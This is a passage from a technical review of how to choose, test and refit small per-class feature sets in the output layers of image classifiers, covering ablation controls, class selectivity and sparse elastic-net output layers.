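| Wide ResNet-101 | 2,048 | 77.9% | 76.0% | 97.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,024 | 72.0% | 63.7% | 88.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 2,208 | 75.3% | 67.7% | 89.9% |
| DenseNet-169 | 1,664 | 73.8% | 66.3% | 89.9% |
| DenseNet-201 | 1,920 | 74.6% | 68.2% | 91.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,280 | 76.1% | 64.8% | 85.2% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 1,280 | 76.4% | 70.5% | 92.2% |
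| EfficientNet-B2 | 1,408 | 76.8% | 67.8% | 88.3% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 1,536 | 76.9% | 64.8% | 84.3% |

Within the ResNet, Wide ResNet and DenseNet families, the ratio rises with depth. But going from ResNet-101 to ResNet-152 adds only 0.3 percentage points, while widening ResNet-50 without adding layers adds ten. Wide ResNets have more filters inside each block, and Badola and colleagues suspect that these help the network separate its features. Neither the number of final features nor accuracy explains the difference, because both kinds of network end with 2,048 features, and Wide ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are almost equally accurate when they use all of them.

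EfficientNets do not follow the pattern. B1 and B2 both have 116 layers by Badola and colleagues' count, yet their ratios differ by four points. B3 is the deepest of the four but has the lowest ratio. Depth may help within some families, but it clearly isn't the main cause of the differences. Keeping 50 features in every network also makes the comparison less fair, since 50 is 4.9% of DenseNet-121's features and 2.3% of DenseNet-161's. A fairer comparison would measure how many features each network needs to keep, say, 95% of its accuracy.

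### Other ways to choose the features

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) tested how many filters are needed to recognize a class. They took the strongest response of each of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet-style network, and trained a linear classifier on these responses for each of 20 kinds of object, such as "cat" or "sofa". They ranked the filters by the size of their weights, then trained a new classifier on the top filter alone, on the top two, and so on, until performance reached 90% of what all 256 filters gave.

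The paper reports that most classes needed around 30 to 40 filters, but its detailed results vary more than that. In the network trained on ImageNet alone, the count ranged from 15 for "person" to 100 for "cow" and "sofa", and only eight of the 20 classes fell between 30 and 40. After further training on the new dataset, 11 classes did, and the range narrowed to 10 to 80. Refitting should keep these numbers down, because the remaining filters can partly compensate for those dropped.

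Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the network mostly spreads its representation of a class over many filters, and that only a few classes, such as bicycles and people, have a filter of their own. Badola and colleagues found a number of the same order of magnitude but concluded that a class needs only a few features. Fifty features is a small fraction of 2,048, but still a lot for a person who has to work out what each one detects.

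*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters* (Nguyen and Weller, 2021) also uses activation, but to label each filter with classes rather than to select filters for each class. According to the paper's summary, a filter is tagged with a class when images of that class frequently activate it, but the method ranks filters by their mean activation over the class's images. In the table above, that would select Features 1 and 5 for "hen", although Feature 5 counts against that class.

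Each class is used as a tag on either a fixed number or a fixed percentage of the filters in each layer. With one filter per class in the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the tags are easy to read. One filter had the tags "goldfinch", "toucan" and "European fire salamander", animals that share a black and yellow pattern. With more tags per filter, the true class of a new image was more often among the tags of the filters that the image activated most. When each class was a tag on 25% of the filters, the true class was among the 50 most frequent tags for 80% of test images. But the average filter then has 250 of the 1,000 classes as tags, and Nguyen and Weller note that more tags make it harder to see what the classes have in common.

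Other methods use the weights as well. *DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) ranks all the output layer's weights by mean contribution over the training data and keeps the highest, in order to detect images unlike the training data. Such images tend to produce small, erratic contributions from many features, and dropping those features makes the logits less variable. On ImageNet, with a detector set to accept 95% of familiar images, this selection reduced the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 58.4% to 34.8%. Dropping the smallest weights instead, without regard to activations, reduced it only to 52.8%.

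Sun and Li also measured ordinary accuracy, which for ResNet-50 fell from 75.2% to 73.4% with 10% of its weights (an average of 205 per class) and to 63.3% with 1% (about 20 per class). The 1% result is close to what Badola and colleagues got with 50 per class, so contribution looks like the better criterion here. The comparison goes the other way on CIFAR-10, where a DenseNet with 1% of its weights (about 3.4 per class) fell from 94.5% to 60.8%, while ResNet-20 kept 84.2% with three per class. The networks differ, so neither comparison is conclusive.

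The poor result may be due to DICE averaging over images of every class, which makes its score for a feature just the weight times the feature's overall mean activation. For example, if a feature has an activation of 5 for hens, which make up 0.1% of the images, and 0 for everything else, its overall mean is 0.005. With equal weights, a feature with an activation of 0.4 in every image would score 80 times as high for "hen", even though the first feature contributes over 12 times as much to the "hen" logit when the image shows a hen. Another possible reason is that a single cut-off for the whole matrix can leave some classes with almost no features.

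*Neuron Shapley* (2020) excludes the 20% of filters that contribute most to overall accuracy before picking the most important filters for a class, so that generally useful features don't fill every set. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a stricter rule that accepts a filter for a class only if that class is the one it responds to most selectively. When they amplified eight filters in a small CIFAR-10 network, the prediction switched to the target class in 76.3% of trials with filters chosen by this rule, 58.9% with filters chosen by selectivity alone and 6.7% with random filters. The amplified activations were 30 to 70 times their normal size, so the test shows that the filters can push the network towards a class, but they may act differently in an ordinary image. The rule would also discard features that are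 evidence for several classes.

A short list can also waste places on near-duplicates. Venturelli, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpretable AI with quantum annealing feature selection*, select feature maps for each image by rewarding importance to the prediction and penalising similarity between the maps. Because every pair of maps matters, the number of possible selections grows exponentially, and they propose using a quantum computer for the search. For a ResNet-18 with all 512 maps, they used simulated annealing on an ordinary computer. With a substantial similarity penalty, the explanations captured less of what the network used. Confidence fell by an average of 18.4% when the network was given only the highlighted regions, compared with 6.3% with almost no penalty and 5.3% for Grad-CAM. Their similarity measure compares where in the image two maps are active, so it can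 treat two different patterns in the same place as duplicates.

### Choosing k, measuring overlap and reporting the result

Using the same $k$ for every class is simplest and gives people the same number of features to inspect each time. But classes need different numbers of features, ranging from 15 to 100 in Agrawal and colleagues' work. Chouman and colleagues found 24 selective filters for "deer" and 29 to 57 for each of the other classes. Disabling eight of the deer filters hurt accuracy on deer only slightly more than disabling eight random filters did, while for the average class the difference was large. A fixed $k$ may therefore miss much of what the network uses to recognize one class and include irrelevant features for another.

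The alternative is to fix the share of the logit that the set must account for and let $k$ vary. However, negative contributions can push this share above 100%. In the table above, the mean contributions to "hen" add up to 3.2. Features 2 and 3 together account for 3.0, or 94%, and adding Feature 4 brings the share to 122%. A share of the positive contributions alone can't exceed 100%, and Features 2 and 3 account for 68% of those. Adding the same constant to a feature's weights for every class changes both kinds of share, so it makes sense to centre each feature's weights across classes first.

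Centring matters for accuracy as well. In the shortened layer, such a shift affects only the classes whose sets include the feature, so two equivalent networks could differ in accuracy after the same cut. It also helps to replace the dropped features with their average activations $\mu_j$ instead of zeros, which only requires a new bias for each class:

$$b'_c = b_c + \sum_{j \notin S_c} w_{cj}\,\mu_j$$

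Without this correction, a class whose dropped contributions were mostly negative gets an unfair advantage over the others.

Researchers also need to know how much the sets for different classes overlap. They usually measure this as the share of features that two sets have in common, compared with the share expected by chance, which is $k/m$ for sets of $k$ features out of $m$. Agrawal and colleagues took the top 50 of 256 filters for each class, where chance overlap is 19.5%, and found little overlap overall but more between related classes. For 50 of 2,048 features, chance overlap is only 2.4%, or about one feature, so ten shared features would be far more than expected.

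The classes' feature sets must overlap when their combined size exceeds the number of features available. Ten classes with five features each could have completely separate sets within ResNet-20's 64 features. But with 1,000 classes and 50 features each, the sets would have 50,000 members in total, and ResNet-50 has only 2,048 features, so the average feature would belong to about 24 sets. Most of the sets' members then can't be class-specific in the strict sense, so the number of sets each feature belongs to and the overlap between pairs of sets are worth reporting.

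A yes-or-no list treats a feature that appears for 90% of a class's images the same as one that appears for 30%. The Bhattacharyya coefficient, which Venturelli and colleagues use, takes the frequencies into account:

$$BC(c,d) = \sum_j \sqrt{p_{cj}\, p_{dj}}$$

Here $p_{cj}$ is feature $j$'s share of all the selections made for class $c$. The coefficient is 0 if two classes never share a feature and 1 if their distributions are identical. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes and all 512 maps, Venturelli and colleagues found that the overlap between classes was fairly even and below 0.30. With only 16 maps, 14 of the 45 class pairs had a coefficient of at least 0.10, and none reached 0.50. The histograms of Badola and colleagues already contain the counts needed to compute the coefficient.

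A single number for the overlap between classes' features can't show whether that overlap is sensible. In *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas looked for groups of filters that are often among the most active together, and then for the classes in which each group recurs. In ResNet-50, one pair of filters recurred for four similar-looking dog breeds, including Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. Another pair responded to both fish and ambulances. The first pair may be useful evidence for several classes, while the second is a reason to check whether the features are polysemantic.

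The images used to choose the sets should not be used to judge them. A set partly fits the quirks of the images it was chosen on, so its accuracy on them will be too high. Badola and colleagues selected on training images and reported on validation images, and Nguyen and Weller used 80% of their images for tagging and the rest for testing. If $k$ is chosen by comparing validation accuracies, the winning accuracy will also be too high, so the choice of $k$ needs a third group of images. On ImageNet, choosing a separate $k$ for each class on the validation images would be especially unreliable, because with only 50 images per class, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about six percentage points. The training set has roughly 1,300 images per class, enough to set some aside for choosing $k$ and keep the validation images for the final result.

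## Testing whether the selected features drive the decision

Researchers use two experiments to test whether a class's selected features drive its decision. The removal test disables the selected features and measures how much accuracy falls, which shows whether they are necessary. The keep-only test disables all the other features and measures how much accuracy remains, which shows whether the selected ones are sufficient. To disable a feature, researchers replace its value with one unrelated to the image, such as zero, before it enters the output layer, so the change affects every class's score.

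Removing features lowers each logit by the sum of their contributions to it, but the effect on accuracy is harder to predict because it depends on whether another class's logit then exceeds the correct class's.

### Necessary and sufficient sets

Suppose Features 1 and 2 both respond to a hen's comb, and in a photograph of a hen, each adds 3 to the "hen" logit. Neither adds anything to the "duck" logit, which comes entirely from the bias.

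| Features left on | Logit, hen | Prediction if duck's logit is 2 | Prediction if duck's logit is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | hen | hen |
| Only one | 3 | hen | duck |
| Neither | 0 | duck | duck |

If the duck logit is 2, Feature 1 is sufficient but not necessary, because Feature 2 keeps the decision the same when Feature 1 is removed. If the duck logit is 4, Feature 1 is necessary but not sufficient. In both cases, the pair is sufficient and necessary.

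Both situations occur in real networks. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) looked for the convolutional channels that each CIFAR-10 class needs in a small network. The network labelled every test image of a bird correctly with only the 42 channels selected for "bird". The full network recognised 82.1% of birds, and it still recognised 28% after those channels were removed. For each of the other nine classes, removing the selected channels reduced accuracy on that class to at most 0.1%. Backups were more common on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where "bag", "ankle boot" and "dress" kept substantial accuracy after removal.

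*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) found the opposite in CLIP, where the selected features were necessary but not sufficient. On their own, they recovered almost none of the model's score, about as little as a random set of the same size. Adding the most active 3–4% of the other features restored nearly all of it. When a random set replaced the selected one, the score stayed low however many other features were added back.

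### Two tests of small sets

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, ran both tests on the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to detect objects. They set one filter's map to zero at a time and averaged the resulting fall in the class's score over images of that class. They counted a filter as discriminative if this fall was more than two standard deviations, measured across all the filters. On average, nine filters per class qualified.

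Removing those nine filters together lowered the average class score by 48.6, from 69.2 to 20.6. Removing the other 247 or so lowered it by only 28.8. The two losses add up to more than the original score, which is possible because non-linear layers lie between these filters and the output. The 16 classes had 105 different discriminative filters, so most of these filters belonged to only one class's set.

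This is good evidence that a few filters matter far more to a class than the rest. But the nine filters were not quite sufficient, since the score fell by about 40% without the others. The test also measured only the score of the correct class, so it doesn't show how often the network would have changed its answer.

Badola and colleagues measured accuracy instead. They replaced features with Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) because they thought zeros would be too drastic a change.

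| Network | Original accuracy | Noise in influential features | Noise in non-influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.17% | 48.97% | 82.24% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.55% | 12.52% | 74.40% |

The selected features clearly mattered more than those in the comparison group, but how much more is hard to tell, because Badola and colleagues state neither the scale of the noise nor how many non-influential features they replaced. If they had replaced all 1,998 of the others in ResNet-50, the experiment would have been a keep-only test. Its accuracy should have been close to the 64.8% that the selected 50 gave on their own, or lower because of the noise. The reported 74.40% is almost ten points higher, which suggests that they replaced only some of the others.

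For ResNet-20, 82.24% is below the 88.59% from keeping five features per class, so it is compatible with replacing all the others. They probably replaced a much smaller group in ResNet-50, perhaps 50 features, since they used groups of equal size to visualize what the features respond to. If the ResNet-50 groups were equal in size, the experiment compared very active features with less active ones. Part of the difference would then appear even if activation were a poor guide to importance, because a less active feature usually contributes less.

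### The dispute over class-selective units

A class-selective unit is one that responds much more to one class than to the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this with the index

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean activation over all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

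Morcos and colleagues disabled units one at a time and recorded how much the network's overall performance dropped. In a CIFAR-10 network, the more selective units were less important, with a rank correlation of −0.428. Nearly all of that correlation came from the early layers. In the later layers, and in a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, selectivity and importance were unrelated. They concluded that highly selective units might be harmful, and that studying them might give a misleading picture of how networks work.

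Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but also measured accuracy for each class separately. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, one unit responded to beds. Disabling it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and 15 for "bedroom". Disabling a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, disabling the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points.

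The two sets of results are compatible. When every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies:

$$\Delta A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} \Delta A_c$$

A 23-point loss of accuracy in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, and small gains in other classes can offset it. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its overall importance, though it was a good predictor of the largest loss in any single class.

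Chance inflates the largest of 365 accuracy losses, especially with only 200 test images per class. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to a layer's units, removed one of the resulting mixtures, and reversed the rotation. Removing these mixtures caused smaller maximum losses than removing actual units, so the specialisation is not just an effect of searching through many classes.

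In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended the tests to groups of units in a VGG-16 trained on the same places. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on training images, then tested the groups on held-out images. They measured balanced accuracy at telling the class from all others, for which guessing gives 50%.

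| Units left on | Balanced accuracy, "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the four most important units, which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered balanced accuracy to 64.0%. Across classes, removing each class's top 20 units left an average balanced accuracy of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points. A small set of units can therefore be both necessary and nearly sufficient for telling one class from the rest, though the 2.1% shows that it helps little with the other 364 classes.

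In *UnAct*, Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) got an even cleaner separation in ResNet-18, where the last block feeds directly into the output layer. Their method makes a network forget a class by finding the channels in the last block that are most active for that class and weakening their incoming and outgoing weights. It then ranks the channels again and repeats the process for up to 20 rounds. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 93.28% to 0%, while accuracy on the others rose slightly, from 95.16% to 95.59%. The method worked almost as well with only five images of the class.

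But Muizz and colleagues also found that masking the class's logit gave about the same accuracies without changing any features. After both kinds of forgetting they compared, a new linear classifier could still detect the missing class almost perfectly from the penultimate layer. A successful removal test therefore shows that the existing output layer no longer recognises the class, but the remaining features may still contain enough information to identify it.

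Morcos et al. and Zhou et al. both found less specialisation in networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations during training. Zhou et al. found that channel dropout reduced specialisation more. It disables random channels during training, which encourages the network to spread information about a class over many channels. The minimum size of a necessary set therefore depends partly on how the network was trained.

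Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected that removal tests show how a trained network responds to losing a unit, but not whether the network needed to learn selective units. They therefore added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity index. Penalising it in a ResNet-18 trained on a smaller version of ImageNet lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20 while losing about two points of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

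These results show that a network can learn to do without selective units, but an ordinary network may still rely on the ones it has, which is what the removal tests measure. Leavitt and Morcos also estimated how much selectivity they could recover by combining units linearly. The penalty reduced this amount in most layers but hardly changed it in the last two convolutional layers. This makes sense because the output layer has to separate the classes with weighted sums, whether or not any single feature is selective.

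*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selective units were important for learning in the first epochs, so the timing of selectivity may matter too. When choosing features for each class, it is better to rank them by their effect on the class than by their selectivity. A snow unit can be vital to "ski resort" while also contributing to several other classes, and Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes matched recognisable concepts better than units important to one or none.

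### How the tests can mislead

#### Using the true label

Some tests use each image's true label to decide which features to disable. A removal test of this kind disables the hen features for photographs of hens and the duck features for photographs of ducks, so it doesn't show how losing the hen features affects the classification of ducks. In a keep-only test, using the label can reveal the correct class to the network, because a network left with only hen features may predict "hen" whatever the image shows.

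In the CIFAR-10 channel study, the full network, made by averaging copies trained on different mixtures of classes, recognised no cats and no deer. With only the channels selected for either class, however, it scored 100% on that class. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* interprets this as evidence that the network still contained working pathways that it did not use. But the score was calculated only on images of the target class, so a set of channels that made the network answer "cat" every time would also score 100% for cats.

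This problem shows up when the network is tested on images of other classes. In *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Qin and Chen (2018) kept about 10% of the filters in the last six convolutional layers of a VGG-16 for each CIFAR-10 class. The reduced networks accepted 98.6% of images of their own class, but also 11.0% of images of other classes. On a test set with 1,000 images of the class and 9,000 others, these rates give 986 correct acceptances and 990 wrong ones.

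Badola and colleagues make a related criticism of class-specific gates, which mask filters according to a label that a new image doesn't have. Their own shortened output layer needs no label, but they don't make clear whether their noise experiment used one.

#### Replacing features with unrealistic values

A pooled feature after a ReLU is never negative, but Gaussian noise often is. Noise also does damage of its own. If independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ replaces the features in a group $R$, it adds a random error to the gap between classes A and B, with variance

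$$\sigma^2 \sum_{j \in R} (w_{Aj} - w_{Bj})^2$$

With a large enough $\sigma$, replacing almost any group would ruin accuracy, so results from noise are hard to interpret without its scale.

Setting a feature to zero can give it an unusual value if it is active in nearly every image. The average can be unusual too, since a feature map that is usually blank and occasionally very active rarely takes its average value. Morcos and colleagues found that setting feature maps to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero in CIFAR-10 networks. At the output layer, replacing a feature with its average only changes the biases, so the same problem need not arise there.

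Replacing features with their averages can also supply information that the test is meant to remove. *FlyHack* (2026) tested which connections in a model of fly vision were sufficient to judge the direction of motion. With all other connections set to zero, a step-by-step search found no sufficient set of up to 60 connections. With the others set to their averages for the same stimulus, it found sufficient sets in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. Only three of those sets contained any path from the light receptors to the output, so the averages must have supplied the missing information. Likewise, if a keep-only test for "hen" replaces the other features with their averages over hen photographs, the output layer still receives most of the feature values of a typical hen photograph.

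The choice between replacing features with zeros and replacing them with averages does not always matter. In language models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that selected sets of neurons were about equally necessary either way.

#### Missing backups and comparing unequal sets

Removing features separately can make a group of duplicates look unimportant. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed units cumulatively, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered accuracy on the class most. Removing the first five lowered a class's accuracy by an average of about 28 points, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference.

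Random sets are a fair comparison only if they are similar in size to the selected set. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) matched set sizes in an audio model. Disabling 22 neurons shared by "anger" and "happiness" lowered accuracy on those two emotions, while disabling 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. But most random features in a large layer may be nearly inactive for the class, so disabling them may have little effect regardless of how well the selection method works. Matching the sets on activation as well shows whether the method found anything beyond the most active features.

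#### Depending on the chosen images

A set may also depend on a few unusual images. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeatedly delete images at random, select a set from those left, and keep only the neurons that appear consistently. If each image has a probability $p$ of deletion and a neuron must appear in more than a share $\tau$ of the sets, its selection is guaranteed, with high statistical confidence, to survive any

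$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or substitutions of images. With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, that is five changes. This is a weak guarantee for a class with 1,300 training images, but the procedure also helped in practice. In keep-only tests on images unlike those used for selection, the stable sets were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. For "African crocodile", the procedure kept neurons that responded to teeth and dropped one that responded to a bird.

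### A protocol with controls

The following protocol addresses these problems for features that enter the output layer:

1. Use separate images to select the sets, choose their size and run the final tests. Repeat the selection on random subsets of the training images and report how much each set changes.
2. For each class's test, disable the same features in every image, whatever its label, and for every class's logit. Replace them with their averages over images of all classes. Then repeat the test with values taken from other images chosen at random, which keeps each value realistic.
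3. Run both the removal and keep-only tests. Record how many images of the class the network still recognises, how many other images it wrongly assigns to the class, and how accuracy changes for every other class.
4. Repeat both tests with at least 100 random sets of the same size, and with another 100 that also have similar activations on images of the class. The selected set should do more damage than nearly all of them when removed, and preserve more accuracy when kept.
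5. Remove the sets selected for other classes too. If removing the duck set hurts "hen" as much as removing the hen set does, the hen set may be important but it isn't specific to hens.
6. Repeat the tests with smaller and larger sets. If removing a set does little damage, remove the next features in the ranking as well, to look for backups.

Matching the activations of the selected features with a random set of the same size is difficult when the method selects by activation, as the histogram method does, because the most active features are already in the selected set. The closest substitute is a larger random set with the same total activation, reported alongside the random set of equal size.

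These controls need little computation at the output layer. ResNet-50's features for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images total about 100 million numbers, so a researcher can store them once and recompute only the final weighted sums for each test.

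## Refitting the output layer so that each class uses few features

Cutting a trained output layer down to a few features per class lowers accuracy, partly because the remaining weights were trained to work together with the removed ones. In 2021, Wong and colleagues instead fitted a new output layer with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, keeping the rest of the network frozen. With about 20 to 30 features per class, a ResNet-50 refitted this way classified 72.24% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 74.03% with its original dense layer.

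### The objective and its penalty

The method first runs every training image through the frozen network and standardises each feature, using its mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ over those images:

$$x_j = \frac{f_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Without this step, the penalty would favour features with large activations, since they need only small weights to have the same effect on a logit. The new weights and biases are those that minimise

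$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{c,j}\left(\alpha\,|w_{cj}| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,w_{cj}^2\right)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, which is small when the correct class $y_i$ of each image gets a high probability. The second is the elastic-net penalty. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proposed it as an improvement on the lasso, which penalises only the absolute size of the weights. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between its two parts.

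The absolute-value part of the penalty produces the zeros. After each fitting step, the solver moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, and any weight within that amount of zero becomes exactly zero. If the amount is 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes about 0.4 and a weight of 0.05 becomes 0. A weight stays nonzero only if its feature keeps reducing the classification loss fast enough to offset this shrinkage.

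The squared part shrinks large weights more than small ones, so on its own it would leave nearly all of them nonzero. But it gives the problem a single solution and encourages correlated features to enter the layer together. Wong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99, which makes the penalty almost entirely a lasso.

Dividing each new weight by $\sigma_j$ and adjusting the biases gives an ordinary output layer for the original features. In the standardised version, feature $j$ contributes $w_{cj}(f_j - \mu_j)/\sigma_j$ to the score for class $c$, measured relative to the feature's average value across images.

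### From a path of models to one model

The solver fits 100 models with different values of $\lambda$. It starts at the smallest value that leaves every weight at zero and goes down to a thousandth of that, initialising each fit with the previous solution. This sequence, called the regularisation path, runs from a model with only biases to one that uses many features.

A feature enters the layer for a class when the average product of its value and the class's prediction error exceeds $\alpha\lambda$ in absolute value. At the start of the path, that average is the covariance between the feature and the label, so the features that covary most strongly with the label enter first. Later features enter because they help reduce the remaining errors. Wong and colleagues suggest using the order of entry to rank features in the original network too. In their example classes, the early features seemed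 to match the object better, though they judged this by eye.

To choose one model from the path, they set aside 10% of the training images and took the sparsest model whose accuracy on those images was within 5% of the best. They describe this threshold as illustrative, and other applications might justify a stricter one. All classes share the same $\lambda$, so the number of features varies from class to class.

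Fitting a path of 100 models on ImageNet required a new solver. The standard program, glmnet, uses coordinate descent, which is hard to run in parallel. The usual optimisers for neural networks estimate each step from a small batch of images and work poorly with the absolute-value penalty. They converge only if the step size falls gradually to zero, which makes the path very slow to compute.

Wong and colleagues built a solver, glm-saga, that uses the most recent gradient for each training image to cancel much of the noise from sampling a batch. For a linear layer, an image's gradient is the product of its 2,048 features and its 1,000 class errors, so the solver needs to store only the errors. Storing the full gradients would take far too much memory, because each of the 1.28 million images would require 2,048,000 numbers.

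On 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 2,048 features each, glm-saga took 33 minutes and glmnet took 776. With only 1,000 images, glmnet was faster, taking two minutes while glm-saga took nine. Glm-saga ran on a graphics card and glmnet on a six-core processor, so the comparison also reflects the hardware. The full ImageNet path took about six hours.

### Accuracy with only the top features

Wong and colleagues then tested how well the ten features with the largest weights for each class account for the layer's accuracy. They measured accuracy with only those ten features, and again with only the remaining ones. Places-10 is a set of ten kinds of scene. The robust networks are ResNet-50s trained on images altered to mislead them.

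| Network | All features, dense | All features, sparse | Top 10, dense | Top 10, sparse | Rest, dense | Rest, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 74.03% | 72.24% | 58.46% | 69.78% | 55.22% | 10.84% |
| ImageNet, wide network | 77.07% | 73.48% | 72.42% | 73.45% | 48.75% | 0.91% |
| ImageNet, robust | 61.23% | 59.99% | 28.99% | 45.82% | 34.65% | 19.83% |
| Places-10, ResNet-50 | 83.30% | 77.40% | 83.60% | 77.40% | 81.20% | 10.00% |
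| Places-10, robust | 80.20% | 77.80% | 76.10% | 76.60% | 76.40% | 40.20% |

For the ordinary ImageNet network, a list of the top ten features is a misleading summary of the dense layer. Using only those features lowers accuracy by nearly 16 points, and the layer still classifies more than half the images correctly when they are removed. In the sparse layer, using only the top ten lowers accuracy by only 2.5 points, and removing them leaves little accuracy.

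On Places-10, the dense layer does as well with just its top ten features as with all 2,048, but it loses only two points without them. The top ten are sufficient but not necessary, because the other 2,038 features include substitutes for them. Sparsity also lowers performance more on this dataset, where the ordinary network loses almost six points.

The test has two biases against the dense layer. Removing ten features leaves 15 for a class that uses 25, but over 2,000 for a class in the dense layer. Ranking features by contribution instead of weight might also have found a better ten to remove.

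Refitting helps some networks more than others. It raises accuracy with the top ten features by 11 points for the ordinary ResNet-50, but by only one point for the wide network, which already did well with few features. Badola and colleagues found the same advantage for wide networks when they kept 50 features per class. Ten features are too few for the robust ImageNet network, whose sparse layer loses 14 points when restricted to them.

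### What people can learn from the sparse layer

Annotators guessed which of three images the model gave the highest probability for an unnamed class. They were right in 63.0% ± 3.0% of tasks with a sparse layer and 35.6% ± 3.1% with the dense layer, while random guessing would be right in 33.3%.

Wong and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes, with ten tasks per class for each layer. They showed every task to five annotators and took a majority vote weighted by the annotators' confidence. To keep the tasks similar in difficulty, they ranked all test images by the probability of the class and drew one from the top 0.01%, one from between the top 1% and 2%, and one from between the top 5% and 10%.

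When the right answer was an image from a class other than the one whose features were pictured, annotators still chose it in 57.3% ± 4.0% of tasks with the sparse layer, compared with 30.6% ± 3.7% with the dense layer. They were therefore doing more than recognising the class from the pictures of its features.

The error bars are about as wide as 95% confidence intervals for 1,000 independent tasks. Ten tasks share each class, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, but a gap of 27 points is too big for this to matter. The study used a robust network because pictures of an ordinary network's features are often hard to interpret. This is a more serious limitation, since annotators might do worse with the ordinary ResNet-50. The robust network's sparse layer had an accuracy of 57.65% and used 39 features per class on average.

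A second study did use the ordinary network. For each layer, Wong and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of classes for which the same feature had a substantial weight. Annotators saw the three images from each class that activated the feature most, said whether all six shared a pattern and, if so, described it in their own words. They also judged whether the pattern belonged to the object or its surroundings. They identified a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer. Both layers take the same 2,048 features as input, so the improvement must come from which features the sparse layer uses for each class.

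Sparse layers also make some errors easier to trace. For each misclassified image, Wong and colleagues scored the features by how much more they contributed to the predicted class than to the true one. Setting a single feature to zero corrected over 30% of the sparse layer's errors on ImageNet. For the robust network, it corrected 26%, or 5,673 images.

To test whether people could see what had caused the error, they showed annotators 1,330 of those images without labels. Each image appeared beside pictures of two features: the top feature for the true class, and either the feature responsible for the error or a random one. Annotators judged that the responsible feature matched the image in 70.7% ± 3.6% of cases, compared with 16.6% ± 2.9% for a random feature. They thought the responsible feature matched better than the true class's top feature in 60.1% ± 3.8% of cases.

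This is good evidence that many of these errors have a visible cause. The 30% is harder to interpret, because removing the strongest evidence for the wrong class will correct almost any error made by a narrow margin. Wong and colleagues also give no equivalent figure for the dense layer. The search needs the true label, so it can diagnose a known error but can't correct new predictions.

Pairs of classes that shared more features in the sparse layer were also confused more often. For example, the robust network mistook piers and suspension bridges for each other, at a rate of 16% in one direction and 24% in the other. The features these two classes shared gave a starting point for finding out why.

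### Whether the new layer explains the original

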